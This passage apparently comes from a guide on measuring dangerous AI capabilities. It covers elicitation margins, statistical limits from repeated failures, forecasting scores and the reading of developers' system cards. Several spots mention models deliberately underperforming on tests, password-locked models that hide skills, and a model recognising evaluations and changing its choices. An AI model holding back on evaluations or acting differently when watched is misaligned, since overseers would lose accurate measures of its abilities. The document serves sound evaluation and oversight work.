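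The markers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way, so they may have been harsh. There were also only two questions, although GPT-5.6 Sol made much the same mistakes on one of them in a different scaffold. And the questions were hard. AI agents have beaten human results at speeding up the training of a small language model, where software marks every attempt, but that task differs from these two in other ways too. A fairer comparison would give agents the same problem with and without a reliable marker. Telling models whether their answers were right raised scores on several benchmarks, which suggests that the marker itself helps.

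Newer models have since overtaken those used in both experiments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

AI models are much easier to test on some parts of a harmful project than on others. Software can immediately confirm that a model has broken into a server. A plan for a months-long campaign is harder to grade, and a high score on break-ins is weak evidence that a model could run such a campaign.

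### People working with a model

A misuse test is meant to measure what a person could do with the model's help, but model-only tests leave the person out. The studies that CSIS cites did include people, and found that AI helped non-experts with written protocols but made no significant difference to laboratory work.

Trials like these measure how much AI helps by comparing people who have it with people who don't. They don't show whether a model's own score predicts how much it helps. To find that out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to several models with different scores, then see whether the people with higher-scoring models did better. Without such results, an evaluator has no sound way to estimate from a model's score how much it would help a criminal.

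An agent's score on its own may understate what an expert could achieve with it and, on a task that also needs practical skill, overstate what a beginner could. In the two research projects, the agents' early ideas resembled those of the human authors, who also found a few of the minor results interesting. An expert supervising an agent might have told it to keep testing a promising idea, and together they could have produced a much better paper. A beginner would probably not have known which idea to keep.

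The same test can therefore understate a model's abilities in one way and overstate them in another. Suppose a model breaks into 40 per cent of undefended test networks. A skilled team with a better scaffold and a larger budget might get it to 70 per cent on those networks, in which case the test understates the model's best performance by 30 percentage points. An ordinary user attacking defended companies might succeed 5 per cent of the time, so the test also overstates success in ordinary use by 35 points. Both errors apply when the skilled team attacks a defended company, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

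A developer who wants to show that a model is too weak to be dangerous can therefore leave the test easy. If the model can't break into an undefended network with a clear goal and a known way in, it is very unlikely to break into a defended one with the same scaffold and budget. But the easy network doesn't make up for a poor scaffold or a small budget, since the skilled team would use a better scaffold and a larger budget.

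## Estimating how much the test missed

A score under one set-up is normally a lower bound on what a skilled actor could get, so a developer arguing from a low score has to allow a margin for what the test missed. Part of the margin covers luck, which statistics can bound. The rest covers prompts, tools and budgets that nobody tried. Evaluators have to estimate that part, and their best evidence is how the score changed as they improved the test.

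### Keeping a record of the search

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist for the institute's research teams. Evaluators choose a baseline, a plain set-up for measuring later changes, then decide how to analyse the results and run a small pilot. They fix major failures, check that the model uses its tools properly, and work through the prompting methods that might help. They also write up changes that made no difference.

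AISI records negative results mainly to stop colleagues from repeating the work, but the record also helps in estimating the margin. Suppose two teams both finish at 30 per cent. One tried two changes, and both helped. The other tried 14, and the last ten made no difference. The first team has more reason to expect that another week's work would raise the score. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that nobody can tell from a pass rate alone what further engineering would gain.

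Failed attempts contain more direct evidence. Guidelines from METR (2024) sort failures by how easily somebody could fix them:

- "Spurious" failures include refusals, bugs that cut off the instructions, and agents that submit unchecked work with most of their tokens left. The evaluator should fix the problem and rerun the task, or count the attempt as a success.
- "Real" failures have no obvious cure, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea. The evaluator should try to reduce them while tuning the set-up but leave them alone in the final test.
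- "Tradeoffs" have a cure that may do harm elsewhere. Telling an agent to check its work less would help it finish long tasks but cause mistakes on others. The evaluator can treat these either way.

Suppose a model succeeds in 12 of 40 attempts, and six of its 28 failures were spurious. It scores 30 per cent, or 45 per cent if those six count as successes. Reruns would probably give something in between, since a model that gets past a bug can still fail later. For an upper estimate, 45 per cent is safer. METR calls its guidelines informed guesses, and it had not tested whether failures fall into these groups.

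### Tuning on some tasks and scoring on others

The more set-ups an evaluator tries, the more luck raises the best score. Suppose a model has a 30 per cent chance of solving each task with any of ten prompts. If the evaluator tries each prompt once on the same 40 tasks, the scores will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about seven percentage points, and the best of the ten scores will be about 41 per cent on average.

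Fresh attempts remove that kind of luck, but the evaluator may also have fitted the set-up to the tasks. If several test servers run the same database, a line of advice about that database will raise the score without helping the model against other servers. METR therefore has evaluators tune the set-up on one group of tasks and take the final score from another. A much higher score on the tuning tasks suggests that they have fitted the set-up too closely to those tasks. METR then recommends trying a less specialised version, in case the tuning has begun to lower the score on new tasks.

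Near-copies of a task should stay in the same group, or solutions will leak from one group to the other. With few tasks, even a fair split can leave some kinds of task out of one group. Redwood Research imagines a developer who randomly assigns five of ten dangerous tasks to fine-tuning and the other five to testing. If only one task involves collusion and it lands in the test group, a model could hold back on that task alone, and the fine-tuning might never correct this.

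Held-out tasks are less suitable for bounding what an actor could do, because an attacker who cares about one company can tune the set-up to that company's network, while the evaluator is not allowed to tune it to a held-out task. METR's guidelines do let evaluators repair trade-offs during the final test as if they were bugs. If the actor has time for such tailoring, the evaluator should make those repairs and report that the score includes them.

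METR also suggests trying the procedure on a password-locked model like those in *The Elicitation Game*. If the model scores 60 per cent with the password and the procedure gets only 48 per cent without it, the procedure missed 12 percentage points. This is about as directly as evaluators can measure a miss. But a deliberately hidden skill may be easier or harder to recover than one that needs a tool nobody has built.

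### What a run of failures rules out

On the most dangerous tasks the score is often zero. The calculation that gave a limit of 2.3 per cent after 128 failures works for any number n of independent attempts:

95% upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

With any higher success rate, a run of n failures would happen less than one time in 20.

An attacker may also try many times. If the success rate is p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) starts from this formula in its work on forecasting. The last column of the table applies the formula to an attacker with 50 attempts.

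| Failures in a row | 95% upper limit on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 50 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | almost 100% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 99.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 92% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 39% |
| 14,900 | 0.02% | 1% |

Sixty failures in a row are compatible with a success rate at which 50 attempts would nearly always produce a break-in. To show that the attacker's chance of success is at most 1 per cent, at the same level of confidence, the evaluator needs about 298 failures for every attempt the attacker can make. At $10 an attempt, roughly what AISI paid for its long hacking runs, the attempts in the last row would cost $149,000 for a single task.

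Sixty failures can also come from five attempts at each of 12 tasks. The limit of 4.9 per cent then applies to the average success rate across the 12 tasks. Any one task could still have a success rate of 45 per cent.

Each of these limits applies only to the set-up that was tested. If a bug cut off the instructions in all 60 attempts, another thousand attempts with the same bug would lower the limit but make it no more relevant to an attacker whose scaffold works.

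### When attempts are not independent

The figure of 92 per cent assumes that attempts are independent and each has the same chance of success. Suppose instead that the model can always break into one server in 20 and never into the others. Fifty attempts at one server then have a 5 per cent chance of success, the same as a single attempt. Repetition helps only an attacker who will accept any server as a target, because trying 50 different servers still gives about a 92 per cent chance of breaking into at least one.

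Learning from failure can have the opposite effect, making the formula's figure too low, because later attempts may be more likely to succeed than the first. Kazdan and colleagues exclude methods in which a model reflects on its last attempt, repairs code after seeing the result of running it, or adapts a prompt meant to get round safeguards.

Attackers may also keep their progress after a failed attempt. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) reanalyse a published test of Gemini 1.0, a long-outdated Google model. The task had four steps, and the model failed all ten attempts at each step, starting from a prepared position. They ask how many single-step attempts the model could make in real use before its chance of finishing the whole task might exceed 1 per cent. From the 40 failures, they can conclude with 97.5 per cent confidence that the chance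 stays within that limit for at least 169 attempts if every failure sends the model back to the beginning, but for only ten if the model keeps each step it has completed.

The gap is so large because a model that has to start over after a failure needs four successes in a row rather than any four. With a 1 per cent chance of success at each step and 20 attempts in total, a model that keeps its progress is about 250 times as likely to finish.

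A network intrusion is often closer to that case, since a stolen password usually still works after the next command fails. Even ten attempts may be too many. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues assume that the model does no better at steps it reaches by itself than at prepared ones, and that no other route to the goal exists, but the 40 failures don't test either assumption.

### From a score to a margin

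In this invented example, a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards if a criminal team could succeed at 50 per cent of a set of hacking tasks. The team can build its own scaffold and pay for 500 million tokens per attempt. The evaluators have 80 tasks, 40 for tuning and 40 for the final score, and they attempt each task five times with every set-up.

| Set-up | Tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|
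| Plain loop, 5 million tokens (baseline) | Tuning | 20% |
| Plain loop, 50 million tokens | Tuning | 31% |
| Planning scaffold, 5 million tokens | Tuning | 29% |
| Planning scaffold, 50 million tokens | Tuning | 36% |
| Developer's own product, 50 million tokens | Tuning | 27% |
| Planning scaffold, 50 million tokens | Held-out | 32% |

The baseline of 20 per cent looks comfortably below the threshold. The larger budget alone added 11 points and the planning scaffold alone added nine. Together they raised the score to 36 per cent, less than the 40 per cent that adding the separate gains would give. Some tasks probably failed because the model made a false start. A larger budget lets the model recover from a false start and a plan may prevent it, so both changes can fix the same task, which counts only once in the score.

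Adding up the gains from separate changes can also underestimate their combined effect. If a plan helped only when the model had enough tokens left to carry it out, providing both a plan and more tokens would improve results by more than the sum of their separate gains. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models built scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, and different scaffolds corrected partly different errors. Evaluators therefore have to test changes together to measure their combined effect.

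The order in which a team tries changes can also mislead it. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, list six changes that researchers made one after another to AlphaCode, an early program-writing model. The share of problems solved started at 6.7 per cent and then went to 6.6, 7.7, 6.8, 10.6, 12.4 and 12.2. A team that stopped after three changes would have thought there was almost nothing left to gain. Several changes in a row that bring little or no improvement are therefore fairly weak evidence that further changes won't help.

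In the invented example, the winning set-up scored 32 per cent on the held-out tasks, four points less than on the tuning tasks. That drop could easily be due to chance. If success rates across tasks have a standard deviation of 40 points, the average over 40 tasks has a standard error of about six points. The 95 per cent range then runs from roughly 20 to 44 per cent, which is still below 50.

But the team can use ten times as many tokens. The winning set-up had solved 33 per cent of the tuning tasks by 25 million tokens and 36 per cent by 50 million, a slope of about 10 points per tenfold increase. If the held-out score kept rising at that rate, it would reach 42 per cent at 500 million tokens, with a range of about 30 to 54. The true range is wider because the slope is also an estimate. The evaluators therefore can't claim that the team would stay below the threshold. They could run some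 of the tasks at 500 million tokens to measure the score directly instead of extrapolating. They could also quadruple the number of held-out tasks, which would halve the range due to chance.

Scaffolds nobody tried might still score higher. At 50 million tokens, the three scaffolds' scores differed by nine points, less than some models' scores varied in Starace's GAIA study. The difference shows that the choice of scaffold matters for this model, but three scores aren't enough to establish how high another scaffold could score.

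Past misses are a better guide. METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically and that their safety margin is large enough. Ideally, another team later tries to beat the score. Suppose other teams have done this for five earlier evaluations and gained 2, 3, 5, 8 and 14 points. If the new case resembles the old ones, there is about a one in six chance that its gain will exceed 14 points. Adding 14 points raises the held-out score from 32 to 46 per cent, before any allowance for chance. The evaluators should report this figure separately, since it rests on a judgement that the cases are alike.

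### Forecasting runs that nobody has paid for

Forecasts are most accurate when they extrapolate only a short way and the method is familiar. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fitted curves to models trained with less computation, then predicted the benchmark accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much, with an average error below three points. However, those models differed mainly in the amount of training, whereas a new scaffold also changes the method.

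Curves of score against tokens are harder to extend. Jorgensen and colleagues found that success on a single task rises steeply around a particular token budget, so the next part of the curve depends on tasks the model has not yet solved. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) also links the gains from extra computation on long tasks to the model's capabilities, so an older model's curve may be a poor guide to a newer model's.

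Repeated attempts raise a similar problem. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) tried to predict how many programming problems a model would solve in all five runs. Predictions based on two runs had an average error of 2.3 points, and a third run reduced it to 1.5. The method worked only because it allowed some problems to be harder than others. A prediction that gave every problem the same chance of success was off by about 34 points.

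Extrapolating from two runs to five is easy compared with extrapolating from 16 to 1,000. If the model solves a task once in every 500 runs on average, it has a 97 per cent chance of failing all 16 runs, which would make the task look impossible. Over 1,000 runs, it has an 86 per cent chance of solving the task at least once.

Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that adding more tasks does not generally remove this ambiguity. If every task gets n runs, the results determine the average success rate for up to n attempts, but usually not for more. Suppose that 30 per cent of a very large set of tasks remain unsolved after 16 runs each. After 32 runs, the unsolved share could be anywhere from 9 per cent, if all the tasks were equally hard, to 30 per cent, if the unsolved ones were impossible. Knowing how many runs succeeded on each task narrows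 this range somewhat.

They also measured the ambiguity on public data with 10,000 attempts at each problem. They calculated what an evaluator could infer from 16 runs on each of an unlimited number of similar problems. In four combinations of model and benchmark, this left the share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts uncertain by a factor of 1.5 to more than 2,600. With 64 runs per problem, the uncertainty nearly vanished in one case, because a single hard problem accounted for the failures and 64 runs were enough to identify it.

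Kazdan and colleagues deal with the missing information by assuming that success rates across tasks follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves. They also spend more of the attempts on the hardest tasks. Their forecasts were more accurate than those of earlier methods, which tended to extrapolate from early gains on easy problems. But when Singh and Singh tried a beta distribution on their four cases, it underestimated the remaining failures on a set of school mathematics problems by a factor of at least 85 and somewhat overestimated them in the other three cases. Overestimating failures is the greater concern when testing for dangerous capabilities, because it makes the model look safer than it is.

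The sample must also resemble the situation it represents. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) predicts how often rare behaviour will appear when a model receives far more queries than anyone could test. This relies on future queries resembling past ones, which is a reasonable assumption for ordinary users but much less so for an attacker looking for a kind of prompt nobody has used before.

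Retests of older models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet show that later methods can improve measured performance a great deal. These cases are a poor basis for an average, because people are more likely to publish a large gain than a failure to find one. The cases may also overstate how much tests miss in current models. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart very tentatively suggested that future systems might rely less on scaffolds, and later results on programming tasks mostly support this.

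### Gains measured in training compute

Davidson and colleagues tried to put all such gains on one scale by asking how much more computation a developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement without the new method. For example, OpenAI researchers had a small version of GPT-3 write 100 solutions to each mathematics problem, and a second model chose the best one. With this help, the small version beat another version that had taken about 26 times as much computation to train, so the gain was worth more than a 26-fold increase in training computation.

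Most of the methods that Davidson and colleagues reviewed improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning a model to use them typically cost less than 1 per cent of the original training. AISI's protocol still refers to gains of five to 20 times, but nearly all of the methods date from 2022 and 2023. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and the researchers whose papers they drew on may have chosen benchmarks that favoured the new methods. They suspect that combining several methods gains much less than the product of their separate gains, but they had too little data to check.

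Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published in August 2025, gives a newer estimate. It compares models trained to reason before answering with their likely predecessors, and puts the gain at around ten times, with individual estimates between one and 100. About a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement. Epoch AI calls the estimates highly uncertain, partly because it had to guess each model's predecessor. Adding this gain to the score of a model that already reasons in this way would count it twice.

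Turning these figures into a margin also requires assuming that test scores rise steadily with the logarithm of training compute. If ten times as much compute raises a score by 15 points, a fivefold gain adds about 10 points and a twentyfold gain about 20. Scores often don't rise this steadily. Using the same assumption, Davidson and colleagues estimated that one pair of methods was worth 1.2 million times as much training on a mathematics benchmark, and they considered some of their estimates of this kind implausibly high.

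They recommend a safety buffer, which means applying safeguards before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. Anthropic's 2023 policy, for example, counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10 per cent of the time, and treated its threshold as met when the model passed half the tasks. A buffer is simple to apply, but its width remains a guess. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a better elicitation method could improve the early-warning skills and the dangerous ones at the same time, leaving no time to react.

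### When to test again

A margin also goes out of date. Redwood Research suggests treating a model's time in use as a series of periods with fixed conditions, and repeating the evaluation as conditions change. Besides the publication of a better scaffold or training method, several events should prompt a new test:

- Tokens become cheaper. If the price halves, the actor can afford twice as many, which in the invented example would add about three points.
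- The actor gains new access, for example because the developer starts to offer fine-tuning or somebody steals the weights.
- A user does something with the model that it failed to do in the test.

Small improvements can add up unnoticed, so evaluators also need to retest on a regular schedule. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that methods applied after training add about a threefold gain in efficiency each year. On a test where ten times the compute is worth 15 points, that comes to about seven points a year. A model eight points below its threshold would reach it in a little over a year, so an annual test would leave little margin.

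Each retest needs some tasks that nobody has used for tuning. A held-out task becomes a tuning task once evaluators change the scaffold in response to failures on it, so they should keep some tasks in reserve from the start. Running the new scaffold on one or two older models also helps, because the difference from their original scores adds another case to the record of past misses.

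## Judging a published evaluation

Readers of a published evaluation can seldom rerun it, so they have to work out from the text which model the testers used, what they gave it, and whether the score supports the conclusion. The text often leaves out much of this information.

### What papers leave out

In the September 2026 version of *Frontier Lag*, David Gringras and Misha Salahshoor examined 18,574 papers that tested named language models in medicine, law, education, programming, science and other fields. They used a language model to extract details from every abstract and from the full text of about a quarter of the papers. Few of the papers concern dangerous capabilities, but they show how researchers usually report tests.

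| What the full text states | Share of papers to which it applies |
|---|---|
| How the researchers prompted the model | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was switched on | 21.2% |
| When the test took place | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
| Every setting that applied to the model | 1.2% |

The researchers also measured how far the tested models were behind the best available. They used Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model and sets GPT-5 at 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful. For each paper, they took the score of the best model on the market at the time of the test and subtracted the score of the best model the paper tested. The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which they could calculate it. That is about 1.3 times the 7.9-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus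 4.5.

The size of the gap is uncertain because so few papers give the date of the test. When a paper gave no date, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that the test took place 180 days before publication. Assuming a full year instead lowered the median gap to 3.83 points, and assuming no delay raised it to 14.84. Among the 746 papers that gave a usable date, the median gap was 3.52 points. The typical paper was behind by all of these estimates, but perhaps by much less than the headline figure.

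*Frontier Lag* warns that a result is not less true because the model tested was behind the frontier. If GPT-4o mini failed at a diagnosis in 2025, that result is still true of GPT-4o mini, and only another test can show whether a newer model would succeed. The study also found no clear evidence that papers with negative conclusions had tested models further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones. Readers go wrong when they apply a result to AI in general, as about half of the papers' abstracts encourage them to do. This mistake is riskiest when an older model failed at a dangerous task, because newer models may succeed.

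Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item reporting checklist called VERSIO-AI. Its three core items are the exact model version, the scope of the claim, and whether reasoning was on. The scope should match the model tested, so researchers should not use results from a small, cheap model to support a claim about the best ones. Two sentences in a methods section would usually cover all three items. But the checklist only shows whether researchers reported their choices, so a fully documented test may still have had a poor scaffold or too few tokens.

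### What developers promise

The largest AI developers publish policies on how they test for dangerous capabilities and what they will do if they find them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) aims to approximate everything the relevant attacker could get out of a model. It calls for testing at the highest settings, with a version of the model that rarely refuses and the best scaffolds available. Even then, it treats one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in use. OpenAI therefore accepts that a low score needs a margin, but the framework gives no figure for it.

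Anthropic's policy, as it stood in 2025, was also based on what an attacker could do. Anthropic required tests on models without safety training and asked evaluators to consider what a realistic attacker could gain from scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting. Google DeepMind was less specific in its 2025 framework, saying it would seek to give models suitable scaffolds and other additions so that tests would reflect the systems people were likely to build. That aim is reasonable for ordinary products, but the tests may not cover an unusual system built by a determined attacker.

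The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has the most demanding wording of the four. Developers that sign it commit to using state-of-the-art elicitation, minimising the risk of underestimating a model, and guarding against models that deliberately underperform. At a minimum, they must match the elicitation abilities of people likely to misuse the model, and the tools and scaffolds it is expected to be used with. This is close to the definition of a ceiling for a given actor, though a developer still has to decide who the actor is and show that its own testers are as good.

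The code also has more legal weight than a company's own promise. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. California requires large developers to publish their frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million per violation, but it is unclear what would count as a violation.

Researchers at SaferAI, which produced that assessment, scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria taken largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and Cohere last with 8, and the median was 18. A company that combined the best commitment on each criterion from all 12 policies would score 54 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, often because its policy used words such as "severe" without a measurable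 definition. The scores cover only written commitments, and a company may test more or less carefully than its policy requires. But the policies are too vague for a reader to predict which test result would lead to which decision.

### Reading a system card line by line

Developers report most of their tests in a system card, a document published alongside a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September. The two models have the same weights, but Fable has extra safeguards and is open to the public, while Mythos is for approved users. Anthropic has since released successors to both, which it describes in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

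Anthropic concludes in the September card that Mythos 5.1 does not cross CB-2, a threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model instead of having to recruit one of the few world-leading specialists. Because Anthropic defines the threshold by what such a capable team could do, it has to show in the rest of the card that the testers got at least as much out of the model as that team could.

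The card is inconsistent about which version of the model was tested. In the summary, Anthropic writes that it ran all the evaluations in that part of the card on the final version of Mythos 5.1. But according to the detailed account, the experts who probed the model generally used an earlier version, as did some of the automated tests on known weapons. Only the automated tests relevant to CB-2 definitely used the final version. Anthropic calls the earlier version representative, but suspects it had somewhat worse scientific judgement than the final one. Poor judgement is one of the main reasons for the conclusion, so this difference could make Mythos 5.1 look weaker than it is. Anthropic says the difference modestly reduces its confidence.

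Anthropic used the earlier, helpful-only version to avoid refusals, but it still refused or underperformed on what Anthropic describes as a small fraction of tasks. Anthropic believes this had no significant effect, but it doesn't say how many tasks were affected, so readers cannot work out how much higher the scores might have been.

The tools varied from test to test. The experts had web search, research tools and a model that could reason at length. In one automated test, the model had a graphics chip and standard scientific software to predict measurements for RNA sequences and design better sequences. Another test, on the protein shells of harmless viruses used in gene therapy, allowed no internet access, though some runs included a specialised protein model. A well-funded team could combine all of these tools and build its own scaffold. Anthropic acknowledges that better scaffolds and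 prompts partly fixed the model's weaknesses, but doesn't say how much they helped. It adds that gaps in ideas and knowledge remained despite persistent effort.

In the RNA test, each attempt was limited to two hours of tool use and 1 million tokens. This roughly matched the two to three hours that human participants had, which makes the comparison fair, but a weapons team would have no reason to keep to those limits. In a second version, Mythos 5.1 had 24 hours, 2 million tokens and eight reports from another model's earlier attempts. It did better on every measure, so the standard test understated what the model could do. Because Anthropic changed the time, the tokens and the information together, the result doesn't show which of them helped.

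The benchmarks Anthropic set in advance applied to the average of eight attempts under each condition, which suits a comparison with human participants. But a team that could tell good designs from bad would care more about the best attempt, and one of the eight beat the top human at prediction. By the formula for a run of failures, a capability with a success rate of up to 31 per cent could also fail to show up in eight attempts.

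A reader can next check what score would have counted as dangerous. On the RNA test, Anthropic set one benchmark at the 75th percentile of 57 human participants and another at the top participant's score. Mythos 5.1 passed the lower benchmark on both design and prediction, and Anthropic concludes that the model matches the top performers in the American labour market. The model also passed the benchmark on the virus-shell test. These results point towards danger, but Anthropic treats passing such tests as necessary but not sufficient for crossing CB-2, so the conclusion depends on the evidence from people.

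The experts rated the model's help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple search) to 4 (rare insights that few specialists could offer). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it a 0. No expert has yet given any Anthropic model a 4. These ratings support the conclusion, but they depend heavily on who the experts are and how well they use the model.

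The evidence from a planning exercise is more mixed. Five biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. The two teams that included plant disease specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell their work from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants said they could not have done the task without the model.

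Anthropic accepts that generalists largely made up for their lack of expertise in this exercise. That is uncomfortably close to what CB-2 describes, although the specialists in the exercise had doctorates but were not world-leading, and the task was to defend crops rather than make a weapon. Because every team had the model, we cannot tell from the exercise how much it contributed to the generalists' success.

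Finally, Anthropic concludes from all this evidence that the model "does not cross" the threshold. It bases this conclusion on four weaknesses: few original ideas, poor strategic judgement, misreported findings from the literature, and badly calibrated estimates and plans. It notes that users who know how to challenge the model catch more of its errors. A well-resourced team would have such users, so some of these weaknesses would hinder it less than they would hinder a beginner. The lack of original ideas is a stronger reason for the conclusion, because the threshold is about replacing the person who supplies them.

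The conclusion is plausible, and Anthropic acknowledges some uncertainty about it. But the evidence supports a narrower claim, that experts did not get world-class help from a slightly different version of the model in the time they had. The card includes no numerical margin for what a better-equipped team could add. Anthropic applied stricter biology safeguards to Mythos 5.1 than to weaker models, which limits the harm if its judgement is wrong.

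The same card also contains a clearer rule. To decide whether Mythos 5.1 could replace Anthropic's researchers, the company used a test called CoBench, in which a model receives the company's code, logs and messages from a past date and has to find the cause of a fault that engineers later solved. Anthropic expects a model able to replace its research staff to score at least 85 per cent, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that. The 85 per cent figure is a judgement, but readers can see what result would have counted against Anthropic's conclusion.

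Anthropic also quotes an outside assessment by METR, which had access to the model for ten business days. METR concluded that the model was probably unable to fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. However, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic and ran a few tests of its own. It also said it was not checking whether the model met any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Outside testing is most useful when the testers can choose their own tasks and spend enough time improving the set-up, so readers should look for those details as well as the tester's name.

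### Do the results support the conclusions?

In 2025, critics complained that developers published high scores and then declared their models safe without explaining the connection. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat experts on three of four biology tests and scored close to the maximum on the fourth. OpenAI described its models as close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but did not say what result would have shown that o3 had reached that point. As evidence of safety, it also said that its models did not do well enough on professional-level hacking challenges, although its Deep Research system had solved 70 per cent of them.

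The critics also thought the scores were too low. Anthropic reported 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, although METR had already got 0.51 from the older Sonnet 3.6. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its own test of AI research, counting one attempt, and later about 0.72 when it allowed several. These examples show that a developer's choice of set-up or scoring could matter more than the difference between one model and the next, but neither shows that a model was dangerous.

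The 2026 card answers part of this criticism, though not as a direct reply. Anthropic argues that automated tests with time limits may miss ways a generally better model makes research more productive, so it needs experts to make an overall judgement. This is a fair reason not to let one score decide, but a weaker reason not to say in advance what the experts would have to find.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes this complaint about the card for the November models. Graders estimated that reproducing the plans from an expert exercise would take 15 working days without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. None of the plans scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic again decided that the model was below CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees, but asks what higher number would have changed the decision. He says such assessments are based on "vibes" and usually lead to good decisions,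 but he doubts that the method will detect when a model does reach the threshold.

Mowshowitz also disagrees with Anthropic about the AI research threshold. The September card listed a sustained doubling of the pace of progress because of AI as one sign of crossing it. Mowshowitz cites a METR estimate from early November that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. If that estimate measures the same thing as Anthropic's threshold, it is too close to 2 and too uncertain to support a confident claim that the company is below the threshold.

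Reporting has improved in other ways. The September card gives token limits, attempts, human comparisons and several of Anthropic's own doubts, so an outsider can now find specific weaknesses. But some of the new information lacks the figure that would make it useful. In 43 per cent of the audits of Mythos 5.2, which examined behaviour rather than ability, an analysis of the model's internal activity suggested that it had treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a choice (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). Anthropic gives almost no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

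Developers also sometimes conclude that a model is dangerous. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra has reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. A better scaffold could only strengthen that conclusion. It still matters which attackers would have those tools and that access.

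The date of the document also matters. OpenAI (2026) revised the GPT-6 Astra system card on 22 September, 19 days after the model's release, to note that it had updated some of its alignment tests and put the new results in an appendix. Anyone who quotes the card should say which version they read.

### What a missing fact may hide

The table is for reports in which the testers conclude that a model is too weak to be dangerous. If a report has a gap, readers can ask the testers about the corresponding mistake, but the gap doesn't prove that they made it.

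| Missing from the report | What may have happened | The model may be |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version and date | The testers used an older or weaker version | More dangerous than reported |
| Number of refusals | Refusals counted as failures | More dangerous |
| Tools and scaffold | The actor has better ones | More dangerous |
| Token and time limits | Attempts ended too soon | More dangerous |
| Number of attempts, and how they were scored | The actor gets more tries than the test allowed, or fewer | More or less dangerous |
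| Checks for holding back | The model did not do its best | More dangerous |
| Checks for leaked answers and cheating | The model did not solve the task properly | Less dangerous |
| Hints, defenders and other test conditions | The test was easier than real use | Less dangerous |
| The score that would have changed the decision | The developer set the threshold after seeing the result | More dangerous, if the developer wanted to release it |
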